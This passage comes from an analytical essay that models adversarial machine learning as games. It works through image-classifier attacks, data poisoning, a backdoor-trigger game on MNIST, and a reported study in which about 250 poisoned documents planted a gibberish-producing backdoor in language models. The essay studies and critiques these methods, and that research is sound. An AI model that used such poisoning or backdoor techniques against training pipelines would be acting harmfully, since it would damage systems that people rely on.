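Here w stands for the network's weights, and error(w) is the share of the positive class that the network misses once α has been added. The cost ‖α‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The number λ, set to 10 in most of the experiments, determines how much errors count relative to cost, and the 1 is there to keep the payoff positive. These settings make sense only if the pixel values are rescaled. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, changing a single value by 20 would make ‖α‖₂ equal to 20, while the error term cannot exceed 10.

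The network's payoff is J_F = Φ − J_L, where Φ is a constant, so the two payoffs have a constant sum.

In the 2021 model, λ multiplies the cost instead of the error:

J_L(α, w) = error(w) − λ · cost_L(α)

The sum of the payoffs now varies with what both players spend:

J_L + J_F = Φ + λ · cost_L(α) + cost_F(w)

The last term is the network's cost of retraining, such as computing time. Solving for the network's payoff gives

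J_F = Φ − error(w) + 2λ · cost_L(α) + cost_F(w)

As written, the formula gives the network a higher payoff when its retraining cost, cost_F(w), is larger. The signs are probably a mistake. If both costs are subtracted from Φ instead of added, the network's payoff becomes Φ − error(w) − cost_F(w), which is higher when the error and the retraining cost are lower. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm never computes cost_F.

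### What a variable sum changes

In a constant-sum game, the attacker's costs count as gains for the defender. Suppose the defender moves first and must choose between networks P and Q. Against P, the attacker's best attack causes 30 points of error at a cost of 10, for a net payoff of 20. Against Q, it causes 25 points at a cost of 2, for a net payoff of 23. The defender would therefore choose P, whereas a defender who cared only about errors would choose Q because it makes fewer.

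In these models, however, the adversary moves first. When the network chooses its weights, α and its cost are already fixed, so the network's best response is to make as few errors as possible, whether or not the adversary's cost is also added to the network's payoff. The adversary therefore faces the same responses in both games, and its best attack is the same if it weighs error against cost in the same way.

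The variable sum therefore matters only through the cost of retraining. If that cost is high enough, the adversary may deliberately hold back, as in the CAPTCHA game with costly retraining. Chivukula and colleagues' algorithm cannot find such an equilibrium because it never compares the cost of retraining the network with the benefit.

### How the adversary searches

Chivukula and Liu tried two search methods, one of them a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of random candidates for α, scattered around the average picture of the positive class, and scores each by its payoff against the current network. It then picks half of the candidates, favouring high scores, and alters them by swapping rectangular patches between pairs and adding random amounts to randomly chosen pixel values. The altered candidates and the remaining unaltered ones form the next generation. In every generation,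 the network retrains on pictures changed by the best candidate so far, so the algorithm scores the next generation against a different network.

Simulated annealing, the other method, repeatedly alters one candidate. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse candidate with probability e^(d/T), where d is the (negative) change in payoff and T is a temperature that falls over time. With the default settings, T starts at 1,000, is multiplied by 0.6 at each step and stops just above 6, with 50 candidates tried at each of the 11 temperatures. Even at the last temperature, the search accepts a candidate that is one point worse about 85% of the time, so it is close to a random walk that keeps a record of the best candidate found. In this version, as printed, the network retrains only after the search ends.

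Both methods need only the network's error rate, so the adversary counts as a black-box attacker, but it needs many queries. Scoring one candidate takes one query for each of several thousand pictures. With a population of 9,000 candidates, one of the sizes Chivukula and Liu recommend, a single generation takes tens of millions of queries.

The 2021 adversary uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, and no longer changes pixels directly. The encoder compresses each picture into a short code made up of the means and variances of a bell-shaped distribution, and the decoder rebuilds a picture from the code. The adversary encodes the positive pictures, adds its changes α^μ to the means and α^σ to the variances, and decodes the result. Its penalty is the size of these two changes. A small change to the code can alter a digit's slant or thickness, while a small change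 to the pixels mostly looks like noise.

By default, the code has 50 means and 50 variances. The search tries moving each mean a random distance towards the average of the negative class and checks whether the payoff against the current network rises. It keeps only the change that raises the payoff most, then does the same for the variances. It repeats this until the error exceeds 10% or the payoff stops rising. Chivukula and colleagues call this procedure simulated annealing too, but it has no temperature, and for each mean or variance it accepts at most one step that raises the error without raising the payoff.

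### When the loop stops

Both papers describe a loop that continues as long as the adversary's payoff rises, but neither printed algorithm matches that description. The 2019 version reverses the test, so the search continues only if the payoff has changed by less than 0.0001. The reported runs took up to 20 generations, so the code that produced them presumably followed the text.

The 2021 algorithm is harder to reconcile with its description. According to the text, a fall in the payoff shows that the game has reached a Nash equilibrium. The printed loop instead exits as soon as the search has raised the payoff and the error is above 15%, before the network retrains on the new attack. If the first search meets both conditions, the network never retrains during the game.

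Chivukula and colleagues discard the network from the loop after each pair of labels. They train a copy of the original network on the manipulated training pictures and present that copy as the secure classifier.

### One round as a tree

The adversary chooses an attack at the root of the tree for one round. Each attack leads to a node where the network sees the changed pictures and then chooses its weights. The real tree has infinitely many branches at both levels, but the small version below has two attacks and three sets of weights. The numbers are invented and give the adversary's payoff, in percentage points of error after subtracting its costs.

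```
Adversary
├── attack A ── Network
│               ├── original weights       50
│               ├── weights trained on A    5
│               └── weights trained on B   40
└── attack B ── Network
                ├── original weights       30
                ├── weights trained on A   25
                └── weights trained on B   15
```

Backward induction starts with the network, which trains on whichever of A or B the adversary chose. This leaves the adversary a payoff of 5 after A and 15 after B. An adversary who anticipates retraining therefore chooses B, although A does far more damage to the original network.

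The adversaries in both papers choose differently, because they score every candidate against the current network. Against the original weights, A scores 50 and B scores 30, so the adversary chooses A. After the network trains on A, B scores 25 and A scores 5, so the adversary switches to B. After the network trains on B, A scores 40 and B scores 15, so the adversary returns to A and the cycle repeats. This loop would never stop under the rule in the 2021 text, but under the printed rule it would stop in the first round with attack A, before any retraining.

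This loop resembles the contest between spammers and filters, in which each side reacts to the other's last move. After the first move, neither side is the leader or the follower, because every move responds to the previous one and precedes the next. A single tree for the whole contest would be many rounds deep, and players in a subgame-perfect equilibrium would take the later rounds into account. An adversary might play a weak attack first so that the network trains for the wrong threat. Players in the loop, however, consider only the current round. The loop models how they adapt, and it need not lead to an equilibrium of any tree.

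### Whether the stopping point is an equilibrium

Suppose the loop stops because the adversary can find no better attack than α* against a network w* that has just trained on it. If both choices are best responses, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, provided retraining carries no penalty. If the adversary's payoff at this point is v, any other attack earns at most v against w*, and the network's best response to that attack cannot increase that payoff. The adversary therefore cannot get more than v by committing to a different attack.

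The two papers call a Stackelberg solution a Nash equilibrium, which would be harmless if the loop had found a Nash equilibrium. But one isn't guaranteed to exist without randomisation, and the tree above has none. The 2021 exit rule doesn't test for one either, because it accepts an attack on a network that has not yet trained against it.

To truly anticipate the network's response, the adversary would have to score each candidate against the network retrained in response to it. With a population of 9,000, that means training 9,000 networks in each generation, so nobody does this. Gradient methods that differentiate through the follower's training approximate it with less computation. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues raise a related objection to alternating updates for language models, which treat the two players equally although only the defender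 contributes to how well the model performs on new data. They propose a Stackelberg formulation instead.

The search is also not guaranteed to find the best attack on the current network. The 2021 method accepts changes to the code one number at a time. If two changes raise the error only in combination, the search will usually reject both, because each alone just adds cost. The genetic algorithm can make such changes together, but only if the combination arises in its population. Chivukula and Liu acknowledge that their solution may be only a local optimum for the adversary. The network's training has the same limitation, since gradient descent may not find the weights that give the fewest errors. If the search misses a stronger attack, the retrained network will appear safer than it is.

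### Error rates before and after retraining

Chivukula and Liu tested their model on eight pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Chivukula and colleagues used seven pairs of digits, and eight pairs of faces from VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of well-known people. In every face pair, the adversary tried to make someone pass for the actor Jackie Chan.

The table gives averages over the pairs. The error is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of positive pictures the network finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

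| | Before attack | Under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits, genetic (2019)** | 10.6% | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| **Digits, annealing (2019)** | 8.3% | 37.0% | 4.4% |
| **Digits, autoencoder (2021)** | 2.4% | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| **Faces, autoencoder (2021)** | 14.9% | 34.5% | 15.2% |

On average, the attacks work against the original networks and retraining on the changed pictures undoes most or all of the damage, but the results vary widely. The autoencoder attack raised the error from 1.5% to 54.7% when it turned 3s towards 8s, but only from 1.9% to 8.8% for 5s. For pictures of the singer and actor Andy Lau, retraining reduced the error from 44.4% to 26.5%, which is still five times its original level.

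Some of the network's errors may be correct readings of the altered images. Chivukula and Liu's examples include a 4 that the adversary has manipulated to look like a 9. If the image changes enough, a person would also read it as a 9, and a network that still classifies it as a 4 has learned something odd. The cost term discourages large changes but does not measure whether a person would still see the original digit.

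The 2019 study also ran a game with five adversaries. Each played separately against the network, which then retrained on all five results. Chivukula and Liu conclude that several adversaries attack better than one, but the ordinary network's average error was lower with five adversaries (about 35%) than with a single genetic search (41.5%) or a single annealing search (37%).

For comparison, Chivukula and colleagues trained six other networks on images from other sources: two synthetic image generators, the fast gradient sign method, the DeepFool attack, and the two earlier search methods. Under the autoencoder attack, these networks misread between 27% and 42% of digits on average, compared with 21.6% for the ordinary network, which had no special training. The table doesn't give the six networks' error rates on unattacked images, so some of them may have been poor classifiers even without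 the attack. On faces, their error rates ranged from 17.5% to 100%, and for one of the eight people the 2019 annealing method had a slightly lower error rate than the new one, at 18.2% against 20.5%.

Chivukula and colleagues conclude that their retrained network is the most secure against various types of attack. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because it tests differently trained networks against a single type of attack, which only the retrained network had encountered before.

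Even its success against that attack has another possible explanation. The positive pictures in the manipulated data have all passed through the autoencoder, which tends to blur them, while the negative pictures are originals. A network trained on this mixture could learn to treat blur as a sign of the positive class. Blur may also have caused part of the damage to the original network. Chivukula and colleagues could have checked both possibilities by encoding and decoding the positive pictures without changing the code in between, but they did not include this control in their comparison.

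Running the adversary's search again on the final network would test the equilibrium claim more directly. In both papers, the "after retraining" figures come from applying previously found manipulations to the test pictures, so they correspond to the payoff of 5 that remains after the network in the small tree has trained on A. An adversary who searched again would find B, which has a payoff of 25.

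## Poisoned training data

Chivukula and Liu's adversaries altered pictures that a network later trained on, but they scored each change against the network as it was at the time. A poisoner has to predict the network that training on the altered data will produce. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) used gradients to make this prediction in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attack is "indiscriminate" because the attacker wants errors of any kind on any picture.

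Poisoning can be modelled as a game in which the attacker leads. The attacker adds points to the training set or alters existing ones. The learner, meaning the defender's training procedure, then fits the network's weights to the resulting data. The test pictures come last, at a chance node, because neither player chooses them.

```
Attacker
├── no poison ── Learner trains ── Chance draws test data ── payoffs
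├── poison P ─── Learner trains ── Chance draws test data ── payoffs
└── poison Q ─── Learner trains ── Chance draws test data ── payoffs
```

Each learner node has a branch for every possible set of weights, but the drawing shows only the one that training selects. The attacker does not know the test pictures in advance, so Lu and colleagues give it a separate validation set and use the average loss on that set in place of the expected payoff at the chance node.

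A poisoner must choose the poisoned points before the network is trained, whereas an attacker who perturbs a picture after training moves last and can fit the change to the finished weights. The same poisoned points must also cause errors on pictures that the poisoner never alters. However, the poisoner can influence the weights, which the other attacker has to take as fixed. To choose the points, the poisoner needs to know how the learner will respond, so Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, the type of network and the training procedure.

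The learner receives the mixture without knowing which points are poisoned. Strictly, all combinations of clean data and poison that produce the same mixture lie in one information set, and a defender who wanted high test accuracy would try to work out which combination was likely. The learner in this model instead minimises its loss on the whole training set, including the poison, so the "defender" is an ordinary training routine that makes no allowance for poisoning.

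### The two-level problem

Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, V the validation set and L the loss. The attacker solves

maximise over P: L(V, w*(P))

subject to w*(P) minimising L(D ∪ P, w) over w

The lower line is the learner's best response, and a solution of the whole problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The size of P is at most a fixed share of the size of D, usually 3%. This share limits the poisoner much as the attack radius limits an attacker who perturbs test images.

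The game is not zero-sum, because the two players measure loss on different data. The learner wants a low loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned pictures, and the attacker wants a high loss on clean pictures, so both can benefit from a poisoned point that the network fits perfectly.

With deep networks, many different sets of weights may fit the mixture almost equally well. The learner then has many nearly equal best responses, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches. This made little difference here, where the accuracy lost to the attack had a standard deviation below 0.1 percentage points over three runs.

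### The total gradient

Write ℓ for the attacker's loss, f for the learner's loss and x for a number the attacker controls, such as one pixel value in a poisoned picture. The direct gradient ∂ℓ/∂x gives the effect of x on ℓ with the weights held still. The total gradient also includes the learner's response:

dℓ/dx = ∂ℓ/∂x − (∂²f/∂x∂w) · (∂²f/∂w²)⁻¹ · ∂ℓ/∂w

The second term follows from the fact that training stops where the slope of f is zero. If x changes slightly, w has to move until the slope is zero again. With a single weight, w moves by −(∂²f/∂x∂w)/(∂²f/∂w²) per unit change in x, and multiplying this by ∂ℓ/∂w gives the resulting change in the attacker's loss.

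Take a model with one weight w, which predicts the same number for every input. Three clean training points have the value 2, and the attacker adds a fourth with the value x. The learner minimises

f = ½[3(w − 2)² + (w − x)²]

and so sets w to the average of the four values, (6 + x)/4. The validation points also have the value 2, so the attacker wants to raise ℓ = ½(w − 2)².

Suppose x = 6, which makes w = 3. The direct gradient is 0, because x does not appear in ℓ. The other terms are ∂²f/∂x∂w = −1, ∂²f/∂w² = 4 and ∂ℓ/∂w = 1, so the total gradient is

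0 − (−1) · (1/4) · 1 = 0.25

Raising x by 0.1, to 6.1, confirms this. The weight moves to 3.025, and the attacker's loss rises by about 0.025, from 0.5 to about 0.525.

The gradient is always zero for an attacker who ignores the learner's response, because poison never appears in the validation loss. The example also shows why a small share of poison has little effect. With 99 clean points instead of three, the same x = 6 moves the weight only to 2.04, and the total gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.0004.

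In a real network, ∂²f/∂w² is a table with a row and a column for every weight, far too large to build or invert. Lu and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method to compute the product they need without building the table. They also train a second network to turn ordinary training pictures into poison, rather than adjusting the poisoned pictures one by one. The labels stay correct, and to a person the poison made for the neural networks looks much like the original pictures.

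### How much accuracy the poison costs

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. A 3% share was 1,260 poisoned pictures for MNIST and 1,050 for CIFAR-10. They then trained a new network on the mixture and measured its accuracy on clean test pictures. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. "Best earlier attack" is the most damaging of the earlier optimised methods they ran on each network.

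| | Accuracy without poison | Flipped labels | Best earlier attack | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, logistic regression** | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| **MNIST, three-layer network** | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| **MNIST, convolutional network** | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| **CIFAR-10, convolutional network** | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-18** | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

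The total gradient method only matches the best older method on logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers, but it has an advantage on neural networks. It is also faster than the back-gradient attack, which estimates the learner's response differently. Against the convolutional network on MNIST, the total gradient method ran for 75 hours and the back-gradient attack for 2,153.

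Several of the earlier attacks already make some allowance for retraining, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of anticipating it. A separate test by Lu and colleagues comes closer to doing so. When they left the target model untrained while searching for poisoned data, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network. With 20 training steps for each attacker step, accuracy fell by 2.79 and 1.50 points, respectively.

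A zero-sum version, in which the attacker tries to raise the learner's own training loss, also failed. Logistic regression lost 0.02 points of accuracy, and the convolutional network gained 0.42. This may be because the attacker can raise the training loss by adding points that are hard to fit, whether or not they do any other harm. In the one-weight model at x = 6, for example, the training loss is 6, and 4.5 of that comes from the learner's failure to fit the poisoned point itself.

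The published poison is probably not the leader's best move. Logistic regression lost 3.22 points to poison designed against the convolutional network, but only 2.79 to poison designed against logistic regression itself. The best poison for logistic regression would have done at least as much damage as any other, so the measured losses are better read as a lower bound on what a poisoner with this budget could do. The convolutional network lost only 0.27 points to poison designed against logistic regression, so an attacker who guesses the wrong type of model may achieve very little.

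Lu and colleagues also reversed the order and report that the attack weakens when the defender leads, with its effect on the convolutional network falling from 1.11 to 0.47 points. They conclude that a network is more robust if the defender acts one step ahead. It is hard to accept that this result describes a defender who really moves first, because poison that arrived after the weights were final could not change them, and its effect would be zero. Their test procedure trains a new network on the poisoned mixture, so the learner still moved last, and the reversal seems to have changed how the computer searched for poison.

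### A backdoor game without a leader

Some attackers poison training data to plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until a picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then gives the label the attacker wants. Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) modelled this as a simultaneous game on MNIST in *Strategic safeguarding*. The attacker overlays a faint wave or ramp on training pictures of the digit 3, without changing their labels, and later overlays it on other digits so that the network classifies them as 3s. The attacker chooses the strength of the overlay in training and at test time, and the defender chooses how strongly to subtract an estimate of the trigger from every incoming picture. In larger versions, the attacker also chooses what share of the 3s to poison, and the defender chooses what share of the inputs to clean.

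The attacker's payoff is the share of pictures that the network labels 3 after cleaning, if accuracy stays above 90%. Otherwise the defender rejects the network and the attacker's payoff is zero. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

With 14 possible strengths for each overlay and 14 for the cleaning, the smallest version has 196 rows and 14 columns. Linear programming finds the equilibrium. If u(i, j) is the attacker's payoff when it plays row i and the defender plays column j, the attacker looks for probabilities p that solve

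maximise v subject to Σᵢ pᵢ u(i, j) ≥ v for every column j

where the probabilities add up to 1. The number v is what the attacker can guarantee whatever the defender does. A matching program gives the defender's probabilities, and by the minimax theorem both programs arrive at the same v.

The game assumes that neither player sees the other's choice, which fits awkwardly with the rule for cleaning. The defender's estimate of the trigger becomes more accurate as the attacker poisons more pictures or uses a stronger overlay, so the defender learns something about the attack from this estimate. A defender would normally use that information to set the strength of the cleaning, but the game makes the defender choose the strength without it.

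In one equilibrium, with half of the 3s poisoned with the wave, the network classifies 95.7% of the triggered pictures correctly and labels 11.5% of them as 3. Kallas and colleagues define the 11.5% figure over pictures of other digits, but the two figures can't both describe such a set, because every picture labelled 3 would then be an error, and at most 4.3% are errors. Most of the pictures labelled 3 must therefore be 3s, which make up about a tenth of MNIST. The backdoor hardly works at this equilibrium, and the reported value of about 0.105 (which the tables print with a minus sign for the attacker) is close to what a network without a backdoor would give.

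The payoffs also reward a defender for ruining its own network. With 5% of the 3s poisoned, in equilibrium the attacker uses the weakest overlay and the defender uses the strongest cleaning. The cleaning reduces accuracy on harmless pictures to 78.6%, so the defender rejects the network and both players get 0. This is the defender's best payoff in the game, even though it has given up a classifier that was about 99% accurate without poison or cleaning. Subtracting something from the defender's payoff when it rejects a network would fix this, but the game would no longer be zero-sum and this linear program would not solve it.

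In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The result does not show that a few hundred documents could lower a model's general accuracy, which is a different task because clean data then directly counteract the poison.

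### Limited reasoning about the opponent

It is harder for an attacker to anticipate the learner if the learner's side also anticipates the attacker. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied this for a network that trains on small batches of pictures arriving one after another. The attacker intercepts each batch and perturbs every picture in it. The defender sees only the perturbed pictures and applies a limited correction, and then the network takes one training step. Both players know the current weights, but the attacker moves first, so it has to predict the defender's correction.

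Chen and colleagues call this a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader, and limit how far each player reasons. A level-0 player does nothing, and each higher-level player best-responds to an opponent one level below. A level-k player may use derivatives of the network's loss only up to order k. Each player considers only the current training step, because the full tree, with thousands of steps and unknown future batches, is too large to solve.

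Even a level-1 attacker looks one training step ahead and considers how a perturbation will change the validation loss after the weights are updated. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the level-1 attack reduced accuracy from about 75% to 17.1%, while a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the current weights, reduced it to 45.6%.

The full set of CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, can itself serve as the payoff table of a small game:

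| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 0** | 73.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| **Attacker 1** | 17.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| **Attacker 2** | 14.9 | 51.1 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| **Attacker 3** | 14.8 | 48.8 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| **Attacker 4** | 12.8 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 55.3 |

Level 4 against level 4 is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker cannot push accuracy below 55.3% by changing rows, and the defender cannot raise it by changing columns. If the players chose their levels in advance, it would not matter who went first. But the margins are tiny, and accuracy at level 1 against level 1 had a standard deviation of 4 points over five runs. Computing time rises steeply with the level, so a player who had to pay for it might well stop at level 1.

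Comparisons between levels also mix the effect of predicting the opponent with the effect of using more computation. Level 1 is by definition the best response to an opponent who does nothing, yet the level-4 attack does more damage to an undefended network (12.8%, against 17.1% for level 1). Higher levels use more derivatives and search steps, and this extra computation accounts for part of their advantage.

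The table omits an option that a real defender would have, which is to train only on clean data. Chen and colleagues give the defender 5,000 clean pictures, and a network trained on those alone, with some standard augmentation, reached 51.8%. A level-1 defender facing a level-4 attacker gets 48.6%, so it would do better to discard the intercepted data.

These losses are far larger than the 5.54 points in the previous attack because here the attacker alters every picture. Lu and colleagues tested this effect separately on ResNet-18. Accuracy was still 85.8% when 80% of the training pictures were perturbed, but fell to 16.7% when all of them were. Even a modest supply of clean data therefore seems to protect a network well.

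### A filter that the attacker can see

A defender can also move before the poisoner, by fixing a rule that removes suspicious points from the training set. If the attacker can read the rule, the tree has a new root. The defender chooses a filter, the attacker sees it and chooses the poison, the learner trains on whatever passes, and chance draws the test data. The defender now leads, and solves

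minimise over filters φ: max over P of L(V, w*(φ, P))

where w*(φ, P) are the weights that result from training on the filtered mixture. The attacker still anticipates the learner, but it has become a follower with respect to the filter.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The defender can remove points with either a high loss or unusual gradients. The attacker can use strange pictures or ordinary-looking ones. Each leaf gives the expected drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

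```
Defender
├── loss filter ────── Attacker
│                      ├── strange pictures     0.2
│                      └── ordinary-looking     2.0
└── gradient filter ── Attacker
                       ├── strange pictures     1.2
                       └── ordinary-looking     0.9
```

Suppose that without a filter, the strange pictures would do 3 points of damage and the ordinary-looking ones 2.1. An attacker who expects no filter uses the strange pictures, and a defender who tests both filters on them will prefer the loss filter, which cuts the damage to 0.2. But an attacker who can see the filter will respond to the loss filter with ordinary-looking pictures, which do 2.0 points of damage. Against the gradient filter, the attacker can do at most 1.2, so backward induction selects the gradient filter, even though it came second in the test.

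The published tests of defences are weaker because they use poison that was not designed to evade the defence. Lu and colleagues ran their finished poison through three filters, each of which removed 3% of the training examples. Removing the examples with the highest loss reduced the damage to the three-layer network only from 1.50 to 1.49 points. Sever, which looks for outliers among the gradients, reduced it to 1.32, and reduced the damage to logistic regression from 2.79 to 2.13. Poison designed to evade Sever might do more harm, and Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add a constraint for that purpose.

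That poison would be hard to find with the total gradient because a filter either keeps a point or drops it. A small change to a picture usually doesn't affect the selection but occasionally changes it abruptly. The gradient doesn't reflect the filter's effect until the point crosses the threshold, so an attacker would need a smooth approximation of the filter or a search method that works without gradients.

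Hiding the filter helps the defender slightly in the example. If the attacker cannot see which filter is in use, the game is simultaneous and has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses the loss filter one time in seven, the attacker uses strange pictures about 52% of the time, and the expected loss is 1.06 points instead of 1.2. As in any two-player zero-sum game, the defender could publish these odds without increasing the expected loss, as long as the actual choice of filter stayed secret.

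## Adversarial training with the classifier as leader

Adversarial training prepares a network for an attacker who, unlike a poisoner, moves after training has ended. It looks for the weights Θ that solve

minimise over Θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over x̄ within ε of x: L(Θ, x̄, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, x̄ is a perturbed version of x, and L is the loss. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this objective standard in a 2017 paper.

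The inner maximum is the attacker's best response to the weights on one picture, and the outer minimum is the classifier's choice of weights. The formula is backward induction written in one line, for this tree:

```
Classifier ── chooses weights Θ
└── Chance ── draws a picture x with label y
    └── Attacker ── sees Θ and x, chooses x̄ within ε of x
        └── attacker gets L(Θ, x̄, y), classifier gets −L(Θ, x̄, y)
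```

The classifier leads, the game is zero-sum, and the classifier's move is a pure commitment to one network.

*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) analyses this game for networks of a fixed width and depth. Most earlier work on deep networks used a simultaneous game, and needed probability distributions as strategies to get a Nash equilibrium. Gao and colleagues object that people deploy a single network with a given structure, and they asked whether a most robust network exists among those with the same structure.

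The classifier chooses K weights Θ, each between −E and E. The attacker chooses a function A that assigns to every picture a perturbation no larger than ε. In a Kuhn tree, the attacker's full strategy specifies an A for every possible Θ, so a single A is only the part of that strategy reached in play.

Choosing one plan for all pictures does not weaken the attacker, because the plan can contain the worst perturbation for each picture. This requires that every picture has only one possible label, a condition Gao and colleagues do not state. If the same smudged digit is sometimes a 1 and sometimes a 7, the two cases lie in one information set, so the attacker cannot choose a different perturbation for each label. The min-max formula would then overstate what the attacker can achieve.

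### Trees with infinitely many branches

Unlike Kuhn's trees, the tree for this game is infinite, because the root has a branch for every point in a K-dimensional box and each attacker node has a branch for every x̄ in the permitted range. Nobody can draw or search such a tree, but nodes, information sets and payoffs keep their meanings, and backward induction still runs from the attacker's move to the classifier's.

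A player who chooses from a continuum may have no best move. If the rules allowed only changes strictly smaller than ε, the attacker could always go a little closer to ε, so the attacker would have no best response for the classifier to plan around.

The leader can have the same problem. Suppose a network gives each label a score, and the loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score. A network that classifies every picture correctly by a margin of 0.2 has a loss of −0.2. Doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doesn't change any predicted label, but it lowers the loss to −0.4, and doubling them again lowers it to −0.8. Without a limit on the weights, the loss has no lowest value and the game has no equilibrium. Gao and colleagues' limit E prevents this.

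In a finite tree, a mixed strategy gives each plan a probability. With a continuum of plans, nearly every plan may have probability zero, so the theory has to assign probabilities to sets of plans instead. Robert Aumann extended Kuhn's theorem to infinite games in 1964.

On a computer, the tree is finite. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Researchers treat the weights as continuous so that they can use gradients, which describe how the loss changes as the weights vary smoothly and are not defined on a finite list of settings.

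### Why an equilibrium exists

Theorem 3.5 in Gao and colleagues' paper states that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, and that the network in this equilibrium solves the adversarial training problem. The equilibrium's existence depends on the loss being continuous, so that small changes in the weights or the picture change it only slightly, and on the weights coming from a compact set, here a bounded box that includes its edges. The claim about adversarial training follows almost directly from the definitions.

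The permitted range around a picture is compact and the loss is continuous, so for every network and every picture the attacker has a perturbation that maximises the loss.

If a small change in the weights changes the loss on every perturbed picture by at most c, then the worst loss on each picture, taken over its perturbations, also changes by at most c. So does the average of these worst losses over pictures. The classifier's objective is therefore a continuous function of the weights, even though the attacker's best perturbation may jump.

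Gao and colleagues then take a sequence of networks whose objective values approach the lowest possible value. Because the box is compact, a subsequence converges to a network in the box, and that network attains the lowest value because the objective is continuous.

A general theorem, which Gao and colleagues cite as Theorem 3.1, guarantees a Stackelberg equilibrium, and a subgame-perfect one, whenever both strategy spaces are compact and the payoff is continuous. It does not cover this game directly, because the set of all functions A from pictures to perturbations is not compact. With a finite set of N pictures, the attacker chooses only N perturbations, so the theorem applies.

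The result would hold even for a class in which every network misclassifies most pictures, so it does not establish how robust the best network is. Gao and colleagues do note that allowing wider and deeper networks cannot raise the best worst-case loss, and that a larger attack radius cannot lower it.

### The margin loss and adversarial accuracy

Someone who deploys a classifier usually cares less about the average loss than about adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attack radius. Gao and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 claims that one particular loss gives both. This is the margin loss of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

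L_cw = (highest score of a wrong label) − (score of the correct label)

The loss is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. According to the theorem, the equilibrium network under this loss has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks in the class.

There is a difficulty. The game minimises the average of the worst-case losses, while adversarial accuracy counts how many of them are below zero. The two can disagree:

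| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Average | Safe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| **Network B** | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.27 | 1 |

A classifier that minimises the average chooses B, although A has twice the adversarial accuracy.

The proof of the theorem relies on Lemma 4.3, which compares the margin game with a counting game where the attacker gets 0 for a picture that fools the network and −1 for one that does not. The lemma first shows that, for any given network, the best perturbations in the margin game are also best in the counting game. This is correct, because a perturbation that maximises the margin will push it past zero if any perturbation can. The lemma then shows, also correctly, that limiting the attacker to these perturbations does not change the possible counting payoffs.

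The proof's last step concludes that the equilibrium network of the margin game minimises the counting payoff. But that network minimises the average margin loss, and no earlier step connects the two minima. In the table, the two objectives rank the networks in opposite order even when the attacker has made its best response to each.

Neither of the paper's two named assumptions rules this out, because neither concerns how the classifier trades off one picture against another. One assumption is that the attacker has a unique best response to every network, and the other is that the weights of a trained network are random values.

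A real classifier, even a very small one, can produce a conflict similar to the one in the table. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1. The classifier computes wx + b, with w and b both between −1 and 1, and chooses label 1 if the result is positive and label 2 if it is negative. Two thirds of the inputs are at x = 0.8 with label 1, the other third are at x = 0.2 with label 2, and the attack radius is 0.1.

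With w = 1 and b = −0.5, the score at 0.8 is 0.3, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.2. The score at 0.2 is −0.3, and the attacker can raise it only to −0.2. The adversarial accuracy is 100% and the worst-case margin loss is −0.2 everywhere.

With w = 1 and b = 1, the classifier always answers "label 1". The worst-case loss is −1.7 on the common input and 1.3 on the rare one, an average of −0.7. The average over all inputs is

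(−1.4w − b)/3 + 0.1|w|

which is lowest at exactly this point, w = b = 1. The margin game therefore has a unique equilibrium network with an adversarial accuracy of 67%, in a class that contains a network with 100%. As stated, the theorem is false.

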